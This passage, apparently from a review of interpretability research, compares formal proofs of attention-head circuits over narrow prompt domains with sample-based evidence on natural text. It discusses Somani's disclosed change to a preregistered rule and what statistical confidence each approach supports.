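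Somani verified the quotation-mark circuit by checking all four of its stated properties over the whole domain. The description is verified only for the altered model and is at most proposed for the original. Somani also changed a preregistered rule requiring each replaced head to matter individually, after one of the two heads failed it. The paper discloses this change, and the final circuit doesn't include that head.

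### Proof over a narrow domain or support on natural text

Two of the studies in the table replaced attention heads with code. Hayes and colleagues imitated heads throughout four language models and accepted programs that matched only part of each head's attention. Somani required the right answer on every prompt, but covered only one head and 1,280 prompts.

One argument for Somani's choice is that near-perfect results on samples can be misleading, as they were for the bracket circuits. A proof also holds over a clearly defined domain, so other researchers can rely on it there without repeating the tests. It can also cover cases too numerous to test individually, such as every small disturbance to the final residual stream.

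However, the proof is about an altered model and provides very little information about the one people might want to understand. There is no proof for the sentiment direction, but patching it also changes answers on real reviews. That evidence is more useful to anyone who wants to know how existing models process ordinary text.

A random sample can support a broader conclusion than a proof over the same number of prompts. If a description were right on 1,280 prompts drawn at random from natural text, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it is wrong on less than about 0.23% of such prompts. Somani's perfect score on 1,280 prompts doesn't support such an estimate, because the same prompts were used to build the circuit.

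An average error rate gives little assurance when someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause errors, or when even one error is unacceptable. A proof is more useful in those situations, provided it covers every input the model could receive.
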